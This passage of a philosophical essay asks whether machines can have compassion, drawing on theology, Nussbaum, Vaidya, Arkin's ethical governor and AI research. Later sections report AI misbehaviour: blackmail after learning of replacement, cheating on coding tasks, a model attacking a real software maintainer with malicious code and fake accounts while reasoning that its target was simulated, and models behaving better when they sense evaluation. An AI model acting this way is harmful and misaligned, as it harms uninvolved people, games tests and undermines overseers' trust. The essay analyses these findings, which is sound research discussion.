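The Catholic Church has taken a similar position. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, states that "no AI application can genuinely experience empathy". It argues that emotions reflect how a whole person relates to the world, with the body playing a central part, and are more than facial expressions or phrases produced in response to a prompt. True empathy, on this account, includes recognising that another person is unique and understanding what that person's silences mean. The note says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but does not qualify its denial of empathy in this way.

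Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), signed on 15 May 2026. In a passage reproduced in BizNewsAsia's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* (2026), he writes that AI systems may "simulate empathy and understanding" but have no moral conscience and do not understand what they produce. According to Deseret News (2026), he also warned that compassion, mercy and forgiveness could be lost when algorithms decide who gets opportunities or resources, and argued that aligning AI with human values would not be enough.

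Part of the Vatican's case depends on its belief that a human being is a single nature of body and soul. A reader who does not believe in souls can still accept that human emotions involve the body, the way a racing heart is part of fear. But the Vatican's requirements for empathy, which include understanding silences, are demanding. Many autistic people find silences and other unspoken signals hard to interpret but care a great deal once they know what is wrong. If they have true empathy, the ability to understand silences cannot be essential to it.

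The importance of the body is also hard to reconcile with the Church's teaching about God, whom Christians call merciful and who, apart from the Incarnation, has no body. Thomas Aquinas, whom the Vatican quotes on the nature of the intellect, held that God's mercy lies in what it does for people, not in a passion that God undergoes. So mercy, at least, does not always require bodily feeling. A Catholic could answer that God is still someone who loves, whereas a program is no one. That is a good answer for a believer, but it means that the objection to machines is that they are not persons, and that their lack of a body is at most a sign of this.

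### Care from something that does not care

Misselhorn thinks the absence of a person matters to patients even when they feel comforted. She argues that a hospital treats a lonely woman as an object if it gives her a machine that simulates empathy, because the hospital assumes that it makes no difference whether anyone is really listening. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), she adds that close relationships need mutual recognition, which a machine cannot supply. The Vatican likewise objects to AI that replaces doctors and nurses, though it accepts AI that helps them to be close to the sick.

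Misselhorn counts a chatbot that detects a mental crisis and offers help as a moral agent in a basic, functional sense. She thinks this status depends on people, so if humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, it would stop being a moral agent, whereas the last surviving human would remain one. The example is not quite decisive, because the chatbot would also have nobody left to help. If a rescue robot pulled a dog out of a flood after the last human had died, it would still have done the dog some good, even with no one there to interpret its action. On Misselhorn's view, though, the robot would have no concern for the dog.

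Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, reach a more favourable conclusion by asking how expressions of empathy make people feel. They suggest that AI could improve people's lives by simulating empathy without some of the biases that lead humans to sympathise more readily with some people than with others. They can accept Misselhorn's claim that the empathy is simulated, but they disagree with her about how much that matters. The answer may depend on what the machine replaces. If a hospital dismisses its night nurses because patients like the chatbot, it has decided that nobody needs to listen. A patient makes no such decision by talking to the chatbot at night because the only nurse on the ward is busy with an emergency.

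## The view that a machine could have compassion of its own

Arkin and colleagues contended that a law-abiding robot exhibits compassion, but they also hoped that later versions of the ethical adaptor would model compassion more directly. They took guilt from a list of moral emotions in which compassion is the only entry under a separate heading for emotions about other people's suffering. Their hope implies that the software lacked something a later machine could have. Someone who shares that hope can agree with Sharkey about the governor and still reject his claim that only human beings can be humane. The main theories of compassion differ considerably on what it is, and therefore on what the later machine would need.

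### Four theories of compassion

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, holds that compassion consists largely of thoughts. In *Compassion & terror*, a lecture from 2002, she says that someone who has compassion thinks that another person is in a seriously bad way, that the person does not deserve it, and that the person's well-being is an important part of their own goals. To illustrate the last thought, Nussbaum borrows an example from Adam Smith, in which a humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man makes many sad remarks and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger in the morning. He knows that the disaster is terrible, but the victims hardly matter to him.

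In *Compassion*, Nussbaum (2008) no longer holds that every kind of compassion requires a thought about whether the sufferer deserves to suffer, because some people and animals have compassion without considering blame. She discusses Rollo, the dog in Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest*, who stays by Effi after her family disowned her for adultery. Rollo presumably has no view about whether she deserved it. Nussbaum adds that the thoughts involved in compassion need not be in words. A machine would seem to meet her conditions if it represented someone's situation as seriously bad and gave that person a place among its own goals.

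A feeling theorist would say that such thoughts may lead to compassion, but compassion itself is something felt. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* makes this objection using anger as the example. Judging that someone has wronged you might cause anger, but it is hard to see how the judgment could be the anger. On a feeling theory, a compassionate machine would have to be conscious.

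William James argued in 1884 that bodily changes directly follow the perception of an exciting fact, and that emotion is the feeling of those changes. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio calls the body's reaction "emotion" and the experience of it "feeling". On either account, a compassionate machine would need a body that another's suffering could affect.

Psychologists such as Paul Gilbert regard compassion as a motive that grew out of mammals' care for their young. Graves and Compson (2024) write in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* that a motive requires a way of detecting a relevant signal and a fitting response to it. For compassion, these are suffering and an action to relieve it. These requirements are probably too easy to meet, since a pendant that detects an old man's fall and phones for an ambulance would meet them. Something with a real motive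 to relieve suffering must also be able to find another way to help when one fails. If the phone line were dead, the pendant would go on dialling, whereas a neighbour who wanted to help the man would run into the street and shout.

### Applying the theories to the governor

| Theory | What a machine would need | What the governor has |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | To represent someone's plight as serious and give that person weight among its goals | Casualty estimates, but no goal of helping anyone |
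| Feeling | To feel concern | No known feeling |
| Body | A body that reacts to another's suffering | No such reaction |
| Motive | To detect suffering and try to relieve it | A check for wounds, but no attempt to treat them |

The governor fails all four, including the two that don't obviously require feeling. Its failure on Nussbaum's theory is the least clear-cut, because she does not require the other person to be in pain. She thinks people rightly have compassion for someone who has lost their mental powers in an accident and seems content. A program that estimates how many people an attack will kill therefore has some information about serious misfortune. But the published procedure does not measure how badly each person is hurt, and it combines casualties and damage to buildings in one "carnage" variable.

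The check for wounded targets comes closest to representing suffering, but the program uses it to identify soldiers who are out of the fight. The check appears in a single condition, "surrendered or wounded (neutralized)", so the program treats a soldier with a shattered leg the same as one standing unhurt with his hands up. In both cases, it requests that friendly forces take him prisoner but does not request a medic.

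The governor starts minimising carnage only after it has established that it must attack, and nothing in it would lead the drone to help anyone. This counts against the reply that people matter to the governor because minimising carnage is one of its goals. The adaptor assesses the damage afterwards and counts the casualties, but only to update the guilt variable. Even Winfield's robot, which does act to help people, responds to danger rather than suffering.

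### Vaidya on anger without feeling

Many people would say that no machine can have compassion because emotions are feelings and machines cannot feel. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls this the naïve argument and attacks the premise that emotions are feelings. He takes anger as his example, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anger normally involves a feeling, a bodily state (such as tension) and a judgment that someone has done wrong.
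2. If the feeling or the bodily state were essential to anger, nobody could be angry without it.
3. People can use meditation and breathing exercises to calm the feeling and the body while remaining angry.
4. The feeling and the bodily state are therefore not essential, which leaves the judgment.

Vaidya gives the example of Carlos, whose breathing practice works so well that he feels almost nothing, though he still judges that someone has harmed him. Carlos can even decide to act on that judgment later, when he is in a better position.

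An opponent could say that Carlos passes through a series of different angers, each with its own feeling and heart rate. Vaidya answers that Carlos would then have a new emotion every time his pulse dropped slightly, even if he noticed no difference. That seems right, but it is harder to answer the objection that Carlos has reduced his anger without ending it. In reply, Vaidya accepts that someone could be angry and feel nothing at all, and regards this as a strength of his theory.

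But a person who judges that someone has done wrong and feels nothing about it may have stopped being angry. A mother who has forgiven her son's killer, for example, still believes that he did something terrible, and she may think that he belongs in prison. If that judgment were enough for anger, she would still be angry after forgiving him. Carlos may differ from her because his feeling would return if he stopped the exercises. In that case, his anger is partly a readiness to feel, which a machine that had never felt anything would lack.

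Vaidya also has to explain fears that persist against a person's better judgment. A man on a high bridge may know that it is safe and be terrified anyway. Vaidya says that the man has feelings like those of fear, but not fear itself, though the man would probably say that he is afraid.

Vaidya extends the argument to machines using the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. Some patients with damage to the brain's visual areas report seeing nothing in front of them but can pick up a pen there when urged to try. Vaidya takes this as a sign that access can occur without experience. He argues that machines with general intelligence would have access consciousness, could therefore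 judge that someone had wronged them, and so could be angry. He thinks they could not be in a rage, because rage has to be felt.

Some philosophers deny that machines can make judgments at all, arguing that a language model does not understand its own sentences. Vaidya replies that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly understand the word "blue" from facts they know about the color, without knowing how it looks.

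Even if all of this succeeds, it doesn't show that a machine could have compassion. Vaidya lists compassion, sympathy and empathy among the states that are essentially feelings. The exception is odd, because people regulate compassion too, and he gives no reason for it. If Carlos can be angry while calm, a paramedic who has learned to stay calm beside a screaming child should still be able to have compassion. Vaidya drew inspiration for his argument from Buddhism and yoga, and Graves and Compson explain that Buddhist teaching pairs compassion with equanimity, which keeps a compassionate person from being overwhelmed.

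Nussbaum's theory also fits compassion better than Vaidya's fits anger. A burnt-out nurse may judge that a patient's pain is serious and undeserved but no longer care. This looks like the forgiving mother's case, but Nussbaum can explain that the patient no longer matters to the nurse's own goals. Philosophy Talk suggests that she includes this reference to the person's own flourishing partly to meet such objections. But it raises a new difficulty for machines, since it is not clear that a machine has any flourishing of its own.

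### A body with something at stake

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that events could be good or bad for the robot itself. Living things must keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within limits or die, and Man and Damasio think feelings help them do so. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to empathy, arguing that AI that merely recognises people's emotions is likely to behave like a sociopath and that engineers should make it vulnerable so that it can share in others' suffering.

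Arkin had already built robots with variables named after bodily needs. *Moving Up the Food Chain* describes a six-legged robot modelled on a praying mantis. Its "hunger" rises steadily with time. When an orange object, standing for prey, reaches the bottom of the camera image, the robot counts as having eaten and its hunger returns to zero. Its "fear" jumps to a high value when a green object comes into view and drops to zero when the object disappears. These names are less misleading than "guilt", because the variables affect behaviour in roughly the way that hunger and fear do. But if the robot never found an orange object, the only consequence would be a larger number, whereas Man and Damasio want a machine that would actually be worse off.

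*Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) describes how a robot might get from its own needs to concern for others. The robot would have simulated hormones and internal variables to keep in balance. It would learn what is good and bad for it, much as a child does, and then learn from watching others. In the main example, the robot sees one agent hit another, who cries out. The robot should respond with an emotion such as anger or compassion, work out who caused the harm and intervene.

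They represent an emotion by four numbers, which stand for hope, fear, relief and frustration. The overall value of the robot's state is

*V* = hope + relief − fear − frustration

Suppose the robot expects a blow to land, so its fear is 0.8 and the other numbers are zero. The value of its state is then −0.8. If the blow misses, fear turns into relief and the value rises to 0.8. The formula doesn't record whether the robot or someone else was about to be hit, so the robot would have to track that separately.

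A robot that finds another's distress unpleasant can make itself feel better by leaving the room, as people sometimes do. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had volunteers watch a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Most of the volunteers whom the researchers had led to feel concern for her agreed, even when they were free to leave. Most of the others left if they could. A similar experiment would be a good test of whether a vulnerable robot has compassion or only discomfort, which it could relieve by switching off its microphone when someone screamed.

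It is also doubtful that compassion requires vulnerability. Nussbaum points out that people imagine an invulnerable god having compassion for mortals, and she finds the idea coherent. In her view, the thought that they could suffer in the same way helps people take another's plight seriously, but compassion does not strictly require it. Man and Damasio could accept this and still think that giving a machine a vulnerable body is the only practical way to make it care.

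Their proposal has a serious drawback for weapons. Arkin wanted robots that had no need to protect themselves and so could wait to find out whether an approaching man was armed. A robot that wanted to preserve its body would have the same reason as a soldier to shoot first. And if the design worked as intended, the army would be sending into battle a machine that could suffer.

### How much the feeling matters

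Some philosophers have thought that people could do without compassion. Nussbaum traces a tradition back to Socrates and the Stoics that opposed it as unworthy of both the giver and the receiver. Immanuel Kant was less hostile, but in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he imagined a kind man whose own grief has left him without sympathy for others. The man still makes himself help them because he ought to, and Kant held that only then does his help have genuine moral worth.

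If Kant is right, feeling is not what makes helping admirable. But a man who helps only from duty is still not compassionate, and unlike the ethical governor, he understands why he ought to help and could have chosen not to. Kant later wrote that people should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons to cultivate their sympathy, because it can lead them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. This makes feeling a sort of backup motive, which a machine that helped reliably might not need.

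The philosopher Michael Stocker gave an example in 1976 that suggests the opposite. A friend visits you in hospital, and you are touched until he makes clear that he came only out of duty. The visit was just as long and the conversation just as good, but most people would be disappointed that he did not come for their sake. It is less clear that they also want him to have a particular feeling, because a friend who came for their sake but felt only tired after a long drive would probably not disappoint them.

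Medical patients also seem to care about more than feeling. Graves and Compson report a study by Baguley and colleagues of what patients meant when they said a doctor cared for them. Listening and paying attention was the most common theme, and following up and running tests came next. Body language and empathy came sixth out of seven. This is some evidence for the motive theory, since someone who wants a patient to get better would follow up. But the patients were describing human doctors and could assume that their doctors had feelings.

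The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people would often treat one another better with less empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves many others in the dark. He cites another experiment by Batson's group, in which volunteers heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Most of the volunteers whom the researchers had asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, while most of the others did not. Bloom instead recommends "rational compassion", meaning concern for people's welfare guided by reasoning about how to help.

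Nussbaum agrees that compassion doesn't require empathy, though she uses "empathy" to mean imagining another's situation. She thinks people can have compassion for animals in factory farms without much idea of what it is like to be a chicken. She and Bloom make a good case against Misselhorn's requirement that a machine share a person's emotion. But Bloom's argument does not show that compassion can be unfelt, because he rejects only sharing others' pain and still describes compassion as a warm concern for them. An unfeeling machine might avoid the bias towards Sheri, but a lottery would too, so avoiding that bias is not evidence of compassion.

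### Proposals for compassionate AI

Graves and Compson want developers to build compassion into AI, starting with health care. They use a psychological definition with five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person in distress, tolerating the discomfort this causes, and acting or wanting to act to relieve the suffering. Software can already estimate emotions from faces and voices. Graves and Compson acknowledge that recognising suffering would take much more work, but they think it no harder than earlier advances such as those in language processing. Understanding that everyone suffers is meant to stop a machine from helping one patient in ways that greatly harm others, a concern close to Bloom's worry about Sheri.

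Graves and Compson see two ways of dealing with the elements of compassion that involve feeling. Developers could follow Christov-Moore's group and try to build a machine that resonates with human distress, or they could treat motivation as more basic than feeling. For the second approach, Graves and Compson argue that how people feel about a situation depends on what they want. This is plausible, but it does not show that wanting to relieve suffering is still compassion when it produces no feeling.

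Graves and Compson also draw on Buddhism to argue that Western writers dismiss the possibility of machine compassion too quickly. In Buddhist thought, a person has no permanent soul or essence and is a changing combination of body, feelings, perceptions, volitions and consciousness. Graves and Compson find rough counterparts to the first four in existing technology, such as robot bodies and computer vision, and see no reason why the combination could not one day include consciousness. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine cannot care because it has no soul. It is less effective against Véliz's objection that machines cannot feel, because Graves and Compson agree that AI still lacks "the sense of being an experiencing subject".

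Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, critics whom Graves and Compson discuss, share Misselhorn's worry about manipulation. Graves and Compson suggest evaluating compassionate AI by its effects, including whether patients trust it, follow their treatment and recover. These are sensible things to measure, but they could make manipulation worse, because developers who trained a system to increase patients' trust might produce one that won trust whether or not it deserved it.

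Other critics, including Sherry Turkle, object that simulated love is never love and that robot companions cannot offer an authentic relationship. Graves and Compson accept that elder care provided entirely by robots would be dystopian, but they expect some robotic care anyway and want it to be as compassionate as possible. They cite Aronsson's finding that some older people in Japan prefer care from a robot because they don't feel obliged to do anything in return. This shows that a robot can be welcome, but it is an awkward argument for giving one compassion of its own, because people might start to feel that they owed something to a robot that really cared about them.

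## What language models show about displayed compassion

Arkin's group chose the name "guilt" for a variable they could as easily have called G1, and Shim and Arkin's robot picked its lines from a script. A language model's words of sympathy come from training, not from a developer's choice of wording. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, including letters of condolence, novels and arguments on internet forums. They then train it to reply as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. If a user writes that her dog died this morning, the model answers kindly because it has learned how people respond to such news.

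Sharkey's complaint about labels in the code therefore doesn't apply directly to these models. But a model that has learned from many condolences would probably write good ones even if nothing in it resembled concern, so kind words are weaker evidence of compassion in a model than in a nurse. Researchers have studied how people judge a model's words, what happens inside the model and whether its actions match what it writes.

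### How people rate the replies

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 participants. Participants read accounts of good and bad personal experiences and compared replies written by an AI and by people. In one experiment, the people were trained crisis responders. Participants preferred the AI's replies and rated them more compassionate, even when they knew which replies were the AI's. Ovsyannikova thinks ChatGPT did well because it picks up fine details and stays objective, according to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*.

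The raters were third parties judging replies to strangers' troubles. A man whose wife has just left him may want a different reply from the one an onlooker would choose for him. The raters also saw only written replies, and much of a crisis responder's skill lies in keeping a frightened person on the phone and finding out whether they are safe.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies to emotional situations from the participants' own lives, but the researchers labelled the replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Their ratings fell if they suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI to help. The effect came mainly from replies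 that stressed shared feeling and care.

These results are compatible. In a hypothetical example, an AI's wording raises a reply's rating by two points, and the reader's knowledge that an AI wrote it lowers the rating by one. The reply would still score higher than a human's in Ovsyannikova's experiments, but in Rubin's it would score lower than the same reply with a human label. Ong and colleagues describe both effects in their review of this research, *AI-Generated Empathy*, and add that people still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it or have rated the AI's reply as more empathic.

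A rating of compassion therefore measures how caring a reply seems to a reader, given what the reader believes about its author. It doesn't measure whether the author cares or whether the reply helped. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* argues that researchers should also study missed diagnoses, inappropriate advice and how patients fare.

Rubin's result suggests that many people want a reply from someone who cares. It doesn't establish that compassion needs someone who can care, because their beliefs about machines could be mistaken, and they may be missing something other than feeling, such as effort. A widow who treasures a letter from her husband's old employer will probably value it less if she learns that the employer's secretary wrote it. The secretary has feelings, but the employer didn't take the trouble to write. Ong points out that an AI is always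 available and never tired. This is useful at two in the morning, but it also means that a long reply takes the AI no effort.

The ratings give some support to the view that humane conduct is enough, but they cover only the writing of kind messages, and Danaher's standard requires much more. Sharkey could accept all these results, because he never denied that a machine could seem compassionate. The results are not evidence either way about whether a machine could have compassion of its own, because they don't show how the model produces its replies.

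### Emotion concepts inside a Claude model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They started with 171 words for emotions, including "compassionate", "empathetic" and "guilty". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym.

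As a model processes text, it represents each piece as long lists of numbers called activations. For each emotion *e*, the researchers computed a vector:

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

Here *m*ₑ is the average activation over the stories about that emotion, and *m* is the average across all the emotions. The researchers also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text. A vector is "active" on new text to the extent that the model's activations there point in its direction.

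The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was still cheerful. Responding to someone's danger rather than their mood is a small part of what Nussbaum asks for. In another test, the "loving" vector became more active just before the model replied, whether the user had lost a job, complained about a useless answer or shared a fact about honey.

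To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's activations or subtracted them while it was working. This is called steering. In one fictional scenario, the model is an assistant at a company and learns from emails that another AI is about to replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers measured how often it tried to blackmail him:

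| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm", or away from "desperate" | 0% |

The added vector was only a twentieth the typical size of the activations. The researchers used an early version of the model for this test because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested.

They also set programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. In one example, the change to the model's internal state led it to cheat without any sign of desperation in its writing.

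This helps with McDermott's test. If the researchers had called the "desperate" vector V40, readers could still see that it is active when a user has received an eviction notice, and that adding it makes the model more likely to blackmail someone. The original name fairly describes what the vector does. The name "guilt" in Arkin's adaptor was much less informative, because the variable responded only to unexpected damage and to criticism.

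Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as human emotions would. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience, and leave open whether a machine could have any. They also point out differences from human emotion. The model has no racing heart or stress hormones. Its vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model also uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories.

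The last difference suggests that the model may play a caring assistant the way a novelist writes a convincing frightened child, without feeling the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model does its work by playing the assistant, so the character's emotions affect real users. This seems right, since a novelist who writes a desperate villain doesn't go on to blackmail real people, whereas a model playing a desperate assistant might. But the reply leaves open whether anyone feels the character's emotions.

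This research provides some of the best evidence that a machine could have compassion of its own, because the model has learned internal states that function in part like emotions. However, the steering results that Sofroniew and colleagues describe in detail are about states such as desperation and calm, and the result closest to compassion is discouraging. A user wrote that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained why coincidences can seem like predictions. With strong steering towards "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint with intention.

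The reply was warmer but worse for the user. A friend with real compassion would want the fear to end and would risk some awkwardness to help, so the "loving" vector seems more related to affection and approval than to concern for someone's welfare. Steering away from the vector made the model's replies harsher.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of another Claude model, Mythos Preview, whose representation of "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while it was doing something it wasn't supposed to, but it went ahead anyway. The guilt variable in Arkin's software is a much cruder representation of wrongdoing, but once it passes the limit, the robot cannot fire. The adaptor is therefore closer to guilt in its power to restrain, although the language model is more sensitive to what counts as wrong.

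Véliz and others who think that caring requires feeling can accept all of this. A better account of the model's functional emotions doesn't show that the model feels anything, but it does make the model's emotional language harder to dismiss as mere phrases.

### When the victim is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and targeted real people. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) records that no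 real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the code and edited the summary it used to keep track of its work. They added as many as sixteen pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

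After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it returned to the task, it attacked just as often as before. With all sixteen additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition usually restrained the model, but sixteen facts about the victim did not. The ethical governor works the same way, blocking an action only when a rule forbids it. A compassionate person lowers the gun on discovering that the figure on a firing range is a man, without waiting for an order.

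The model's reasoning also favoured the attack. For example, it often took evidence that the maintainer used AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument in the tested models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them.

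Mythos 5 was not unique. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked after the same kind of evidence had led them to answer that an attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Models that attacked had considered possible harm to real people or systems in their reasoning in 11 to 57 per cent of those runs, depending on the model.

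The follow-up experiments were simulations, and a model that suspected this might attack without being indifferent to real victims, just as a pilot can crash in a flight simulator without being indifferent to passengers. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, because it recognised the simulation too often. But this defence doesn't apply to the original incident, in which Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real.

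People's actions also fall short of their words. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Some were on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan. Only 10 per cent of the students in a hurry offered help, compared with 63 per cent of the students with time to spare. Few people would conclude that the hurried students had no compassion. Like Mythos 5, they were absorbed in a task, and some may hardly have noticed the man. But they only failed to help him, whereas Mythos 5 was causing the harm and continued after the researchers had presented it with the facts.

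Someone who thinks humane conduct is enough should conclude that Mythos 5 was not humane in this situation, however considerate its answers were. The finding doesn't count against that view, but it shows that kind words are too small a part of a model's conduct to judge it by. It supports Sharkey's warning more directly, because someone who had read only the model's answers would have badly misjudged what it was about to do. If compassion is an inner organisation, the finding also shows what the model lacked, because the harm to the maintainer affected its answers but had no measurable weight against finishing the task.

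Véliz might see in this result a machine to which moral reasons do not matter, and that would be a fair description of the episode. But the result doesn't establish her claim about feeling, because the hurried students could feel and most of them walked past.

Newer models attacked less often, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in this experiment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain Opus 5.5's restraint. If so, the model is a little like an official who treats detainees well during inspections, and its good record is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't think it is being evaluated.

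### Whether a trained character carries over

Mythos 5's actions did not match its answers, but training a model to speak differently can sometimes change how it acts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. The model had opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it took them 22 per cent of the time on average.

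The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The assistant acted well in both sets, so most of the improvement came from the reasons.

A smaller set of examples worked even better. In these, a user had a moral problem and the assistant, which faced no temptation of its own, gave thoughtful advice. Training on this advice reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero. The researchers had needed about 28 times as much text to get a similar result from examples in which the assistant itself was tempted. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

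Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. Some described a character's inner life, for instance as it stayed calm in a difficult conversation.

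Training a model's character is a little like bringing up a child. Parents tell children stories about kind people and explain why hitting hurts, and people don't usually think the resulting kindness belongs to the parents. So the fact that a model learned its character from others is not a good reason to deny that its compassion could be its own. It matters more whether the character holds in situations the training didn't cover. A child who shares her sweets only at the kitchen table, where her mother taught her to, has learned manners rather than kindness.

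The evidence on this point is mixed. The advice examples affected behaviour in quite different situations. But Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good character may have been partly tied to the name, in a way that a person's kindness is not. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed and when they asked what the model itself believed.

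By May 2026 Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet later Claude models still attacked in UK AISI's experiments. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered only a limited range of failures. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check this.

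Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic and worked on the study of emotion concepts, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is also concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasons a less reliable guide to what they will do.

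These findings support the view that a machine could have compassion of its own more strongly than they support the claim that any current model has it. Training can give a model reasons that affect how it acts in unfamiliar situations, which the governor's fixed rules could not do. But compassion that depended on the model's name, or disappeared during a long programming task, would be of little use to the person using the model.

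## Whether rules or learned models can supply judgment and mercy

While sniping from the British lines in the First World War, the writer Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the bather. The philosopher Michael Walzer retells this story and several others like it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not fire at a man running along a parapet and holding up his trousers with both hands. An Italian lieutenant, Emilio Lussu, watched an Austrian officer light a cigarette and found he could not shoot a man who was alone and unaware of him. He asked his corporal to do it, and the corporal also refused.

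All of these enemies were lawful targets. A soldier in a bath has not surrendered and is not wounded, and he may be back at his machine gun within the hour. Orwell and Lussu showed mercy, since they spared men whom the law permitted them to kill. They also used moral judgment, because they gave weight to something about the particular man that no rule required them to consider.

### The bather and the governor

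Suppose an armed robot with Arkin's ethical governor had seen the bather instead, while authorized to use lethal force. It would first have to identify him as an enemy soldier, which might be difficult without a uniform. Holding fire because it was unsure who he was would not be mercy. But suppose his position in a German trench is enough to identify him.

No prohibition applies to the naked soldier, because he has not surrendered or been wounded and there is no hospital or cultural landmark nearby. The robot is obliged to fire if the rules of engagement require attacks on enemy soldiers in that area. A single bullet aimed at a man on his own should cause no collateral damage, and the governor's table permits such a shot at every level of military necessity. All four conditions hold, so the robot fires, and the program never uses the fact that he is naked.

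Without such an obligation, the robot would spare the bather, but for the same reason it would spare every other enemy soldier in the area. Mercy means choosing not to do something one is free to do, and the procedure has no step at which the robot could make that choice.

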